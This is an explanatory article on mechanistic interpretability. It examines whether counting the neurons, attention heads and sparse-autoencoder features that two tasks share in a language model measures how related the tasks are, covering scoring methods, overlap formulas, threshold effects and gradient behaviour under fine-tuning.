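# Shared neurons, attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features as a measure of how related two tasks are

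## What two tasks can share inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. One model can judge whether a film review is favourable, translate a sentence into French and add two numbers, all using the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computation inside such networks, compare two tasks by running inputs from each through the model, listing the internal parts that each task uses, and counting the parts that appear on both lists. Some treat the count as a measure of how related the tasks are.

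Such a measure would be useful mainly for anticipating the side effects of fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on data from one task or domain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* that improving performance on the target task often worsens it elsewhere, and that most research examines these side effects only after training. Counting the components two tasks share in the base model, the model before fine-tuning, could in principle give some warning.

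Deciding whether a film review is positive and deciding whether a restaurant review is positive are similar tasks. "The acting was dreadful" and "the soup was dreadful" differ in subject, but the same word shows that both are negative. If a language model has components that detect praise and complaint, both review tasks should use them, while translating English into French should depend more on French vocabulary and word order. In an invented example, 100 neurons might matter for each task, with the two review tasks sharing 60 and translation sharing 10 with each of them. These counts would match the common-sense view that the review tasks are more closely related to each other than to translation. Whether we can learn anything more from the counts depends on what a neuron is and what it means for two tasks to share one.

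### Parts that have weights

Most current language models are transformers. For each token of the input, a transformer keeps a running vector, and every layer of the network adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some normalisation steps,

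$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention layer moves information between tokens. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum of the parts' outputs, a researcher can isolate or remove one part's contribution, which makes it possible to list the parts and count them.

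Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard MLP layer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one hidden unit of this layer. Its input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ are one row of $W_1$, and its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ are one column of $W_2$. The neuron computes a single number, its activation $a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot h + b)$, and adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. A neuron with input weights that match words like "dreadful", and output weights that raise the score of the token "negative", would serve both review tasks.

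The Llama, Gemma and OLMo model families use a gated version of this layer. Each neuron in it has three weight vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$, $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output vector, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. In the Llama variant, the neuron's activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot h)$, where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the same neuron adds its output vector on some inputs and subtracts it on others. Two tasks can therefore rely on a neuron with opposite signs and still be counted as sharing it.

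An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer. It has its own matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ (some newer models let groups of heads share the middle two). The first two matrices produce a query at the current token $t$ and a key at each token $t'$ up to it. The better the query and key match, the larger the attention weight $A_{t,t'}$, and the weights for each $t$ add up to one. The head then adds

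$$W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_V h_{t'}$$

to the stream at token $t$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of where to read is separate from what the head moves. The attention weights depend on the text, so a head that fetches an adjective in a film review may fetch something quite different in a sentence that awaits translation. Two tasks that share a head have its weights in common, and possibly little else.

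Neurons, heads and whole MLP blocks are all called "components" because they have their own weights, but a model has far more neurons than heads or blocks. The five models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) had roughly two to four billion weights each, with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Because a block contains thousands of neurons, two tasks can both need the same block without needing any of the same neurons. The paper's results are consistent with this. Lists of heads and blocks overlapped even for addition and school science questions, while lists of neurons hardly overlapped except between the two halves of a single benchmark.

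### Parts that matter for a task

A neuron can fire on a task without affecting the answer. Researchers can test for an effect directly by ablation, which means switching off or replacing a unit's activation to see what the model gets worse at. Zero-ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean-ablation sets it to its average over some dataset, which keeps it nearer to the values that the rest of the network normally receives. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, consisting of parts and the connections between them, that researchers consider causally responsible for a behaviour.

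Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 small short template film reviews that end in "This movie is" and traced the completion to a circuit of nine attention heads. Some of these heads copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to a later occurrence of the word "movie". Others move it from all three words to the last token, where the model predicts "great" or "terrible". In a separate test on real one-sentence film reviews, they ablated the single residual-stream direction that separates positive from negative words, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy.

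A newspaper critic's restaurant review and an angry diner's probably share a sentiment signal inside a language model, but only in part. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, in several tones and for several audiences. They then compared the texts' internal vectors in a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model. The average difference between positive and negative versions pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975, where 1 means the same direction. For individual pairs of texts, however, this direction accounted for only about 17 to 30% of the squared difference, and some of the rest varied with tone and audience.

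Translation is also an imperfect contrast to sentiment tasks. Tigges and colleagues fitted one of their sentiment directions to only sixty English adjectives, and it gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. A translation prompt full of opinions will probably activate sentiment units too, whether or not the French output depends on them.

Ablating units one at a time is slow, so many researchers instead rank them by an attribution score, which estimates how much a unit's activation affects the output on the task. Others rank units by how strongly they activate. The units that pass a chosen threshold form the task set. Overlap is the degree to which two task sets contain the same units, and there are several formulas for it.

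### Neurons with several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. This one could be in the task sets of both Korean translation and web-server debugging, which would add one to the count of shared neurons even though the tasks are unrelated.

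One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons by having features share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, but when each was rare, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

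A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a separate, smaller network that researchers train on activations $x$ recorded at one place in the model. Its encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$. The first term favours an accurate reconstruction, and the second drives most entries of $f$ to zero. Each entry $f_i$ measures how strongly one SAE feature is active, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is that feature's direction in the model's activation space. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of a 512-neuron layer into 4,096 features and argue that the typical feature has a meaning that people can understand.

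Counting shared features should be cleaner than counting shared neurons, but an SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ never exactly equals the original activation $x$, and Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether features are real constituents of a model or a convenient description after the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether circuit research needs SAEs. They tested subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") in Llama 3.1 8B. When they left about 200 neurons intact and mean-ablated the rest, the model preferred the correct verb form almost as strongly as before. SAE features did no better. But agreement is a narrow task, and the neurons in a small circuit can still do other jobs elsewhere, which complicates comparing tasks by the neurons they share.

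### What fine-tuning can modify

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples with correct answers. It lowers a loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to those answers, in many small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\eta$ is a small step size, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The weights include the input and output weights of every neuron and the matrices of every head, so fine-tuning can change a neuron or a head directly. Anyone with the model from before and after fine-tuning can measure how far the weights of that neuron or head moved.

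The weights that define an SAE feature, in $W_e$ and $W_d$, belong to the SAE rather than the model, and they stay fixed while the model trains. Saying that fine-tuning "modifies" a feature means that the feature fires differently when the same SAE reads the fine-tuned model's activations. Suppose a feature has encoder weights $(0.5,\ 1)$ and a bias of $-0.3$, with $b_d$ at zero, and a certain review produces $x = (1,\ 0)$. The feature fires at 0.2. Fine-tuning then changes an attention head a few layers earlier, and the same review now produces $x = (1,\ 0.6)$, so the feature fires at 0.8, four times as strongly. Measuring this change does not identify which of the model's weights caused it.

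Zhang and colleagues compare two versions of a model this way, using one SAE for both. This assumes that a feature still means the same thing in the new version, which they believe is usually true.

### Three claims about overlap

Overlap might be informative in three different ways, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The relatedness claim is that tasks that are more similar by some independent standard share more units. The two kinds of review should therefore overlap more with each other than either does with translation. Without such a comparison, a high score for one pair is weak evidence that the two tasks are related, because some parts of a model may be used in every task.

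According to the transfer claim, overlap predicts whether training on one task affects the other, either by improving performance (transfer) or by damaging it (interference). Overlap might predict only that some effect will occur, or it might also predict which kind, which would be much harder to show. Fine-tuning on restaurant reviews could make the model better at judging film reviews. It could also teach the model to treat "cold" and "slow" as complaints, which would lead it to misjudge reviews that use those words to praise a film.

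The modification claim is that the neurons and heads both tasks use should be the ones whose weights change when the model is fine-tuned on either task. For SAE features, the corresponding claim is about changes in firing.

The relatedness claim can hold even when the modification claim fails. For example, the 60 neurons shared by the two review tasks might already detect praise and complaint well when someone fine-tunes the base model to rate restaurant reviews from one to five stars instead of answering "positive" or "negative". The model then needs a link from sentiment to the digits 1 to 5, which training may build in late neurons that fell below the threshold for both task sets. If the 100 neurons that change most include only 5 of the shared 60, overlap would have ranked the three tasks correctly but been wrong as a prediction of which neurons would change. The film task may still change,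 because the new link uses the sentiment signal that film reviews also produce. The model may therefore start to give films stars too, through shared neurons whose weights hardly changed.

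## How an overlap score is computed, and what the threshold does to it

The review example in the previous section started with a list of 100 neurons for each task. To make such a list, a researcher chooses inputs, scores every unit on them, and keeps the units that score above some threshold. The researcher then compares the lists for the two tasks. The choices at each step can raise or lower the overlap even if the tasks stay the same.

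### Choosing inputs and token positions

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) measured neuron overlap among 46 tasks in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks fall into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of minimal pairs of prompts, which differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The researchers kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, because neurons identified on a task the model fails would reflect something other than doing the task.

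The choice of second prompt strongly affects which neurons get credit, because a neuron with the same activation on both prompts in a pair gets none. For multiple-choice science questions, Li and Subramani made the second prompt by reordering the answer options without changing the question. Such pairs probably give more credit to neurons that track the letter of the right answer than to neurons that encode the scientific knowledge. Li and Subramani also reordered the options for multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, so the two tasks might overlap simply because both require choosing a letter.

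A neuron's score also depends on which tokens are counted. Han and colleagues scored each neuron only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, while Li and Subramani added up scores over all tokens. Suppose a neuron detects the plural at "keys" in "The keys on the table", and attention heads then carry that information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "are" or "is". Adding up scores over all tokens can count this neuron, but scoring only the last token would miss it.

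### Scoring by activation or by effect

The simplest score is the activation. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) uses it to compare human-written prompts with machine-generated ones, many of them gibberish, that get the same facts out of two OPT language models. The paper counts a neuron as used if its activation is above zero on more than 20% of the inputs. This method requires only ordinary runs of the model, but it also counts neurons that fire without affecting the answer.

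To measure a unit's effect with activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the unit's activation with its value on the paired prompt, and records the change in a metric $M$, such as the score of "are" minus the score of "is". *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that this takes on the order of $n \times k$ runs for $n$ prompts and $k$ units. For 1,000 prompts and 300,000 neurons, that would be 300 million runs.

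Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If $a$ is the unit's activation and $a'$ the value that would replace it, then to a first approximation

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

One backward pass gives the gradient $\partial M / \partial a$ for every unit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) therefore uses only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many units there are.

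The choice of $a'$ determines which ablation the formula approximates. Setting $a' = 0$ gives $-a\,\partial M/\partial a$, which is activation times gradient with the sign flipped, and estimates the effect of zero-ablation. Using the unit's average activation for $a'$ estimates mean-ablation, and using its value on the paired prompt estimates activation patching. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on "The keys on the table" and 1 on "The key on the table", and $M$ rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect is $-0.6$ for zero-ablation and $-0.4$ for patching. A second neuron with the same gradient and an activation of 3 on both prompts also gets $-0.6$ for zero-ablation but 0 for patching. The choice of $a'$ can therefore determine whether a neuron that is always on enters the task set.

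The estimate assumes that $M$ changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$, which is often false. On a task that involved completing the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the estimates and the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Yet on two of three tasks, their method was better than an established, slower one at recovering circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. The scores seem more reliable for drawing up a shortlist than for measuring the size of any one effect.

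Their method, edge attribution patching, scores connections instead of units. An edge runs from one part of the model, $u$, to a later part, $v$, that reads $u$'s output from the residual stream. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the two prompts, and $L$ is a loss such as $-M$, the edge's score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. Two tasks can share both $u$ and $v$ without sharing the edge between them, so the overlap of edges can be much lower than the overlap of parts.

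Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed a weakness of this score. Suppose $M$ rises with a neuron's activation up to 1 and is flat above that, and the activation is 3 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Patching would lower $M$ by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching finds no effect at all. Their version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients: it averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts,

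$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens at the model's input. They use $m = 5$. If the neuron's activation in the example moves evenly from 0 to 3, the five blends put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, which averages 0.2, and the estimated change in $M$ is $-0.6$. That is still too small, but the neuron is no longer invisible.

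Hanna and colleagues tested both versions on six tasks in GPT-2 small by keeping only the highest-scoring edges and giving all other edges their values from the second prompt. Both kinds of circuit shared most of their parts with circuits found by slower causal methods, but the EAP-IG circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as the older version's, and better on some tasks. A circuit can therefore overlap heavily with another and still lack a few parts that matter. There are other ways to compute the gradient, and two of them can select quite different units for the same task.

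Researchers must also decide how to treat negative scores before applying the threshold. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, which keeps those that push against the right answer. Han and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over all examples, then keep only neurons with positive totals, which support the right answer. A neuron that helps on half the examples and hurts equally on the other half has a total of zero.

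### Comparing two task sets

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two task sets, $|A|$ the number of units in $A$, and $|A \cap B|$ the number in both. The most common measure is the Jaccard index, the shared units divided by all units that appear in either set:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}.$$

Another option is to write each set as a vector, with a 1 for every unit in the set and a 0 for every other unit, and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors. This equals $|A \cap B| / \sqrt{|A|\,|B|}$, which is the geometric mean of the two containment fractions, $|A \cap B|/|A|$ and $|A \cap B|/|B|$. Each containment fraction is the share of one set that is also in the other.

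Here are two invented cases in a model with 1,000 neurons. In both, the tasks share 40 neurons.

| | Sets of 100 and 100 | Sets of 200 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Cosine | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Containment fractions | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| Shared neurons expected by chance | 10 | 10 |

The Jaccard index is lower in the second case, although 80% of the smaller set is also in the larger one. Even if the larger set contained all 50 neurons of the smaller one, the index would be only 0.25. The containment fractions are the better measure when one task is a step in another, as reading a number is a step in adding it.

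Real task sets can differ in size far more than this. Li and Subramani's figures for one of their settings in Gemma 2 2B imply a set of about 6,900 neurons for the colour questions and about 170 for the harder of their two science benchmarks. Even if the larger set contained every neuron in the smaller, their Jaccard index could not exceed 0.025. Some of the near-zero neuron overlaps in that paper may therefore reflect set sizes as well as what the tasks have in common.

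The Jaccard index is easier to interpret when the two sets are the same size, but it is still lower than many readers would expect. Han and colleagues report an average of 0.129 for two tasks in the same domain, which corresponds to sharing about 23% of the neurons on each list.

### How much two random lists share

Even lists that have nothing to do with each other share some units. Suppose each list is a random selection that includes a fraction $p$ of all units. A unit is on both lists with probability $p^2$ and on at least one with probability $2p - p^2$, so the Jaccard index to expect by chance is about

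$$J_0 = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

The Jaccard index expected by chance is 0.0005 if each list holds the top 0.1% of units, 0.05 at 10%, 0.11 at 20% and 0.33 at 50%. An index of 0.33 is therefore far above chance for lists of the top 0.1%, but no higher than chance for lists of the top half.

Han and colleagues repeated their analysis at four thresholds. The table gives their average Jaccard index in percent and adds the chance level from the formula.

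| Neurons kept | Chance | Same domain | Different domains | Same ÷ different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.05% | 0.025 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| top 0.1% | 0.05 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| top 1% | 0.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| top 5% | 2.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 |

Tasks from different domains overlap more at the 5% threshold than tasks from the same domain do at 1%. A reader who compared a study of related tasks at 1% with a study of unrelated tasks at 5% would conclude that the unrelated tasks were more closely related.

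Raw overlaps from studies with different thresholds therefore cannot be compared. Kervadec and colleagues report overlaps of 33 to 66 on a scale of 0 to 100 for prompts of the same type, and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. All of the first range and much of the second are above the 12.9 that Han and colleagues found for related tasks. This does not show that human-written and machine-generated prompts are more alike than two arithmetic tasks, because Kervadec and colleagues' threshold rule does not fix how many neurons pass, and the overlap expected by chance depends on that number. A score of 26 would be well above chance if 20% of neurons passed, since chance alone would give 11, but barely above it if 40% passed, since chance would then give 25.

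### Where researchers draw the line

Some units are active on nearly any text, so they add to the overlap of every pair of tasks. How much they add depends on the kind of threshold.

The loosest rule puts a neuron in a task's set if its activation is above zero on any input. Every neuron that is always on then enters every set, and the sets grow with the amount of data. A neuron that fires at random on 1% of inputs has a 63% chance of entering the set after 100 inputs and is almost certain to enter after 1,000. Collecting more examples would therefore make two unrelated tasks seem more alike.

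Requiring a neuron to fire on a minimum share of inputs, such as the 20% used by Kervadec and colleagues, removes that problem, but neurons that fire on everything still pass. The requirement also counts a neuron that fires weakly on every input and excludes one that fires strongly on a tenth of them. In models with gated layers, treating a neuron as firing only when its activation is above zero also misses neurons with large negative activations, which can affect the answer just as much.

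Selecting a top percentage of units fixes the size of the sets, so the chance level is known in advance. However, units that are always on take places that other units could have filled. If 30 of them always rank highest and two tasks share nothing else, the Jaccard index is 0.18 for lists of 100 and 0.43 for lists of 50. A stricter threshold makes the problem worse here, because the same 30 units fill more of each list. The problem is especially likely when researchers rank units by activation. Attribution with paired prompts gives a low score to a unit whose activation barely changes between the two prompts, which should exclude many always-on units.

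The meaning of a percentage threshold also depends on which components are counted. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, only 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features received a score on any one prompt, because most were inactive on both versions of the prompt. The paper's "top 10%" of features is a tenth of those that received a score, or less than 1% of all features, whereas its "top 10%" of neurons is a tenth of all neurons in the model.

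Studies of circuits often keep a fixed number of edges. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, counted shared edges this way for several kinds of arithmetic. Addition and subtraction shared 51 of the top 100 edges with multiplication and division, 187 of the top 500, and 357 of the top 1,000. The overlap fell from 51% to 36% of the list, as one would expect if a core of general-purpose edges sits near the top. The share of a model's edges that a fixed number represents also depends on the model's size. In GPT-2 small, 1,000 edges are 3% of the 32,491 between its heads and MLP blocks, but they would be a much smaller share in a larger model.

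Researchers can instead set the threshold by how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits of 1 to 2% of edges that recover at least 85% of GPT-2 small's performance. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of edges so that their circuits would recover more than 70% in a larger model on harder tasks. This kind of threshold is easier to interpret than a round number, but tasks that need more edges get larger sets, which affects the Jaccard index as described above.

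Li and Subramani use a consensus rule. They take the top $K$% of units for each of 1,000 prompts, and the task set consists of those that appear for at least a share $P$ of the prompts. This protects against a few odd examples, but it favors units that are used for every prompt, and these may well be the ones used for every task. With $K = 10\%$ and $P = 50\%$, the sets for all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads was an attention sink, which directs most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text regardless of content. For neurons, however, the sets are nearly empty at $P = 100\%$, because hardly any neuron is in the top 10% for every prompt of a task.

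### Why attention heads have no "off" state

An inactive ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero, which gives a natural line between active and inactive. Attention heads lack such a line because their attention weights sum to one, so a head always reads from some token and almost always adds something to the residual stream. When no token is useful to a head, it can attend to the start of the text, a pattern called an attention sink, but its output may still be nonzero. Selecting heads that are "active on this task" would therefore put practically every head into every task set.

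Measuring how sharply a head focuses its attention does not solve this. Kervadec and colleagues measured focus by the share of tokens needed to account for 90% of the attention. An attention sink would count as highly focused by this measure, though it may do nothing specific to the task.

Researchers therefore have to define "off" by choosing a replacement for the head's output. Zero is convenient, but Li and Subramani call it arbitrary because nothing makes zero a neutral output for a head. Hanna and colleagues add that zeroing even an unimportant head can break the model if zero is far from the head's normal output. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every input, and later layers have come to depend on it. Zero-ablation would make the head look essential to every task, while mean-ablation would change nothing and make it look irrelevant. The mean-ablation result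 is more useful for comparing tasks, because a constant output cannot help the model tell one answer from another. Zero-ablation may be the better test of what the model needs in order to work at all.

### Making scores comparable

The simplest correction is to divide the number of shared units by the number expected by chance. In a model with $N$ units this enrichment is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|\; N}{|A|\,|B|}.$$

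Enrichment is 4 in both invented cases above, so it corrects for unequal sizes, but it still depends on the threshold. Two identical lists have an enrichment of 1,000 if they contain the top 0.1% and 2 if they contain the top half. The alternative $(J - J_0)/(1 - J_0)$ is 0 at chance and 1 for identical lists at any threshold, but between those two points it can also change with the threshold.

Above-chance overlap is very weak evidence that two tasks are related. In Han and colleagues' study, even tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random lists would at the 0.1% threshold.

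The formula can also go wrong in the other direction if it pools different kinds of unit. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. In Li and Subramani's EAP-IG results, a typical task set at the 10% threshold has 22 to 24 members, most of them MLP blocks. For random lists of a tenth of all parts, the formula gives a chance level of 0.05. But two random lists of 22 MLP blocks out of 26 must share at least 18 and would share between 18 and 19 on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.73, which is close to the paper's average for this model. Random comparison lists should therefore contain the same number of each kind of unit as the real ones, as the control sets in Li and Subramani's ablation experiments do.

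The overlap between unrelated tasks is a better baseline than the overlap between random lists, because it includes the units that every task needs. Han and colleagues compared pairs of tasks within a domain with pairs across domains. When they reassigned the domain labels at random 10,000 times, a gap as large as the one they observed almost never appeared. The unrelated tasks should also resemble the related ones in format. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template with two solved examples, which could raise their overlap regardless of what the model computes.

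The paper checks this in two ways. First, the researchers ran the same prompts through GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails at the reasoning ones. With the language tasks excluded, tasks from the same domain overlapped only 1.6 times as much as tasks from different domains, so the templates alone seem to produce little of the pattern. Second, they tested whether belonging to the same domain still predicts overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It does, but the coefficient is only 0.14 when they measure similarity with a model trained to compare sentences, against 0.38 to 0.47 with cruder measures. Similar wording and meaning may therefore account for a good part of the raw difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap.

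A researcher can also avoid the cut-off altogether. One way is to rank all units by score for each task and correlate the two rankings. The difficulty is that a model may have 300,000 neurons of which a few hundred matter, so the correlation mostly describes the order of the neurons that do not. Another way is a weighted Jaccard index,

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)},$$

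where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are unit $i$'s scores on the two tasks, all non-negative and scaled to add up to one. Strong units count for more and there is no line to draw, but a single unit can dominate. If one neuron has half of the total score on both tasks and the tasks share nothing else, $J_w$ is already 0.33. The cosine of the two lists of scores has the same weakness, but it can use negative scores, so a neuron that supports the right answer on one task and opposes it on the other lowers the result.

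The most informative option is to report the overlap at many thresholds, along with the chance level and the overlap of unrelated tasks at each. In Han and colleagues' results at four thresholds, the advantage of related tasks is concentrated among the highest-scoring neurons and shrinks as weaker ones are included. Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable, because any two lists become alike once they include most of the model. The most important check is whether the task pairs keep the same ranking by overlap. In Wang and colleagues' results, the scores change with the length of the list, but addition and subtraction share more edges with multiplication and division than with number sequences at all three lengths.

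If changing the threshold changes the order of task pairs by overlap score, the finding depends on the threshold. A strict threshold may be justified, because weak neurons add noise, and keeping only the top 20% of neurons improved the prediction of transfer in work discussed later. But a researcher who tries several thresholds and keeps the best one should test it on task pairs that weren't used to choose it.

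## What gradient descent implies about shared neurons

An overlap score describes the model before fine-tuning. Whether it can predict what fine-tuning will do depends on how training affects the neurons that a task uses. For a ReLU neuron, we can work out most of this effect in a few lines of calculus.

### The gradient for one neuron

For a ReLU neuron at token $t$, let $z_t = w_{\text{in}} \cdot h_t + b$, and let its activation be $a_t = \max(z_t, 0)$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream just after the layer. This gradient is the error signal at token $t$, and moving the stream slightly against it lowers the loss.

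The output weights affect the loss only through $a_t\,w_{\text{out}}$, so their gradient is the error signal times the activation, summed over the training tokens:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{out}}} = \sum_t a_t\, g_t.$$

A small change to the input weights changes the activation only where the neuron fires, and each unit of activation changes the loss by $w_{\text{out}} \cdot g_t$. Therefore

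$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{in}}} = \sum_t \mathbb{1}[z_t > 0]\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot g_t)\, h_t,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[z_t > 0]$ is 1 if the neuron fires at token $t$ and 0 if it does not. The bias has the same gradient without the factor $h_t$.

If the neuron is silent on every training token, all the terms in both sums are zero, and a step of plain gradient descent leaves the neuron unchanged. But training also changes earlier layers, and therefore $h_t$, which can activate the neuron later. For example, a neuron with $z_t = -0.1$ on "the soup was dreadful" in the base model may reach $+0.1$ after a hundred steps, and its gradient can then be nonzero. A list of active neurons made from the base model won't include it.

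A neuron gets a gradient only if it fires and the error signal is non-zero. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the right token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives that token. This is $-0.5$ when $p$ is 0.5 but only $-0.001$ when $p$ is 0.999. If the base model already classifies restaurant reviews almost perfectly, the neurons behind that ability get almost no gradient from training on more of them, however strongly they fire.

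Contributions from different tokens can also cancel. Suppose a neuron has activation 2 at a token with error signal $(0.3,\ 0)$ and activation 3 at a token with error signal $(-0.2,\ 0)$. The contributions to its output weights are $(0.6,\ 0)$ and $(-0.6,\ 0)$, which sum to zero. But each training step uses a small batch of examples, so the two tokens may fall in different steps and move the weights in opposite directions.

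Attribution scores take the error signal into account, which activations alone do not. With the loss as the metric, the estimated effect of zero-ablation is, apart from its sign,

$$\sum_t a_t\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot g_t) = w_{\text{out}} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{out}}}.$$

The score therefore measures only the part of the gradient that lies along the neuron's current output weights. In the earlier star-rating example, a neuron that fires on complaints but doesn't yet affect the digits could have an attribution score of zero and still get a large gradient towards the digit 1. So attribution is better at finding neurons that already affect the output than neurons that will come to affect it through training.

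The gradient of task A's loss depends only on data from task A, so a neuron gets the same update whether or not task B also uses it. There is therefore reason to expect training on task A to change the neurons that task uses, but no reason to expect larger changes in the ones it shares with task B. If the shared neurons do change more, the cause must be some other property, such as firing more often. This is a problem for the modification claim even without any weight measurements.

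### Where silence does not protect a neuron

Most current models do not use ReLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU, the gated layer in Llama models, as the most widely adopted design of its kind, and lists Qwen3 and Mistral among its other users. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is $a = s(u)\,v$, with $u = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h$, $v = w_{\text{in}} \cdot h$ and $s$ the Swish function, also known as SiLU. For a single token, the gradients are

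$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{out}}} = s(u)\,v\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{in}}} = s(u)\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot g)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{gate}}} = s'(u)\,v\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot g)\,h.$$

Swish is zero only at $u = 0$, where its slope is 0.5. A gated neuron whose activation is exactly zero at that point can still get a gradient on its gate weights, so the rule for ReLU neurons fails even there. Such exact zeros are also rare. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compares versions of a language model with 1.5 billion weights. With ReLU in the gate, 94.8% of the gate's outputs were exactly zero, but with SiLU practically none were.

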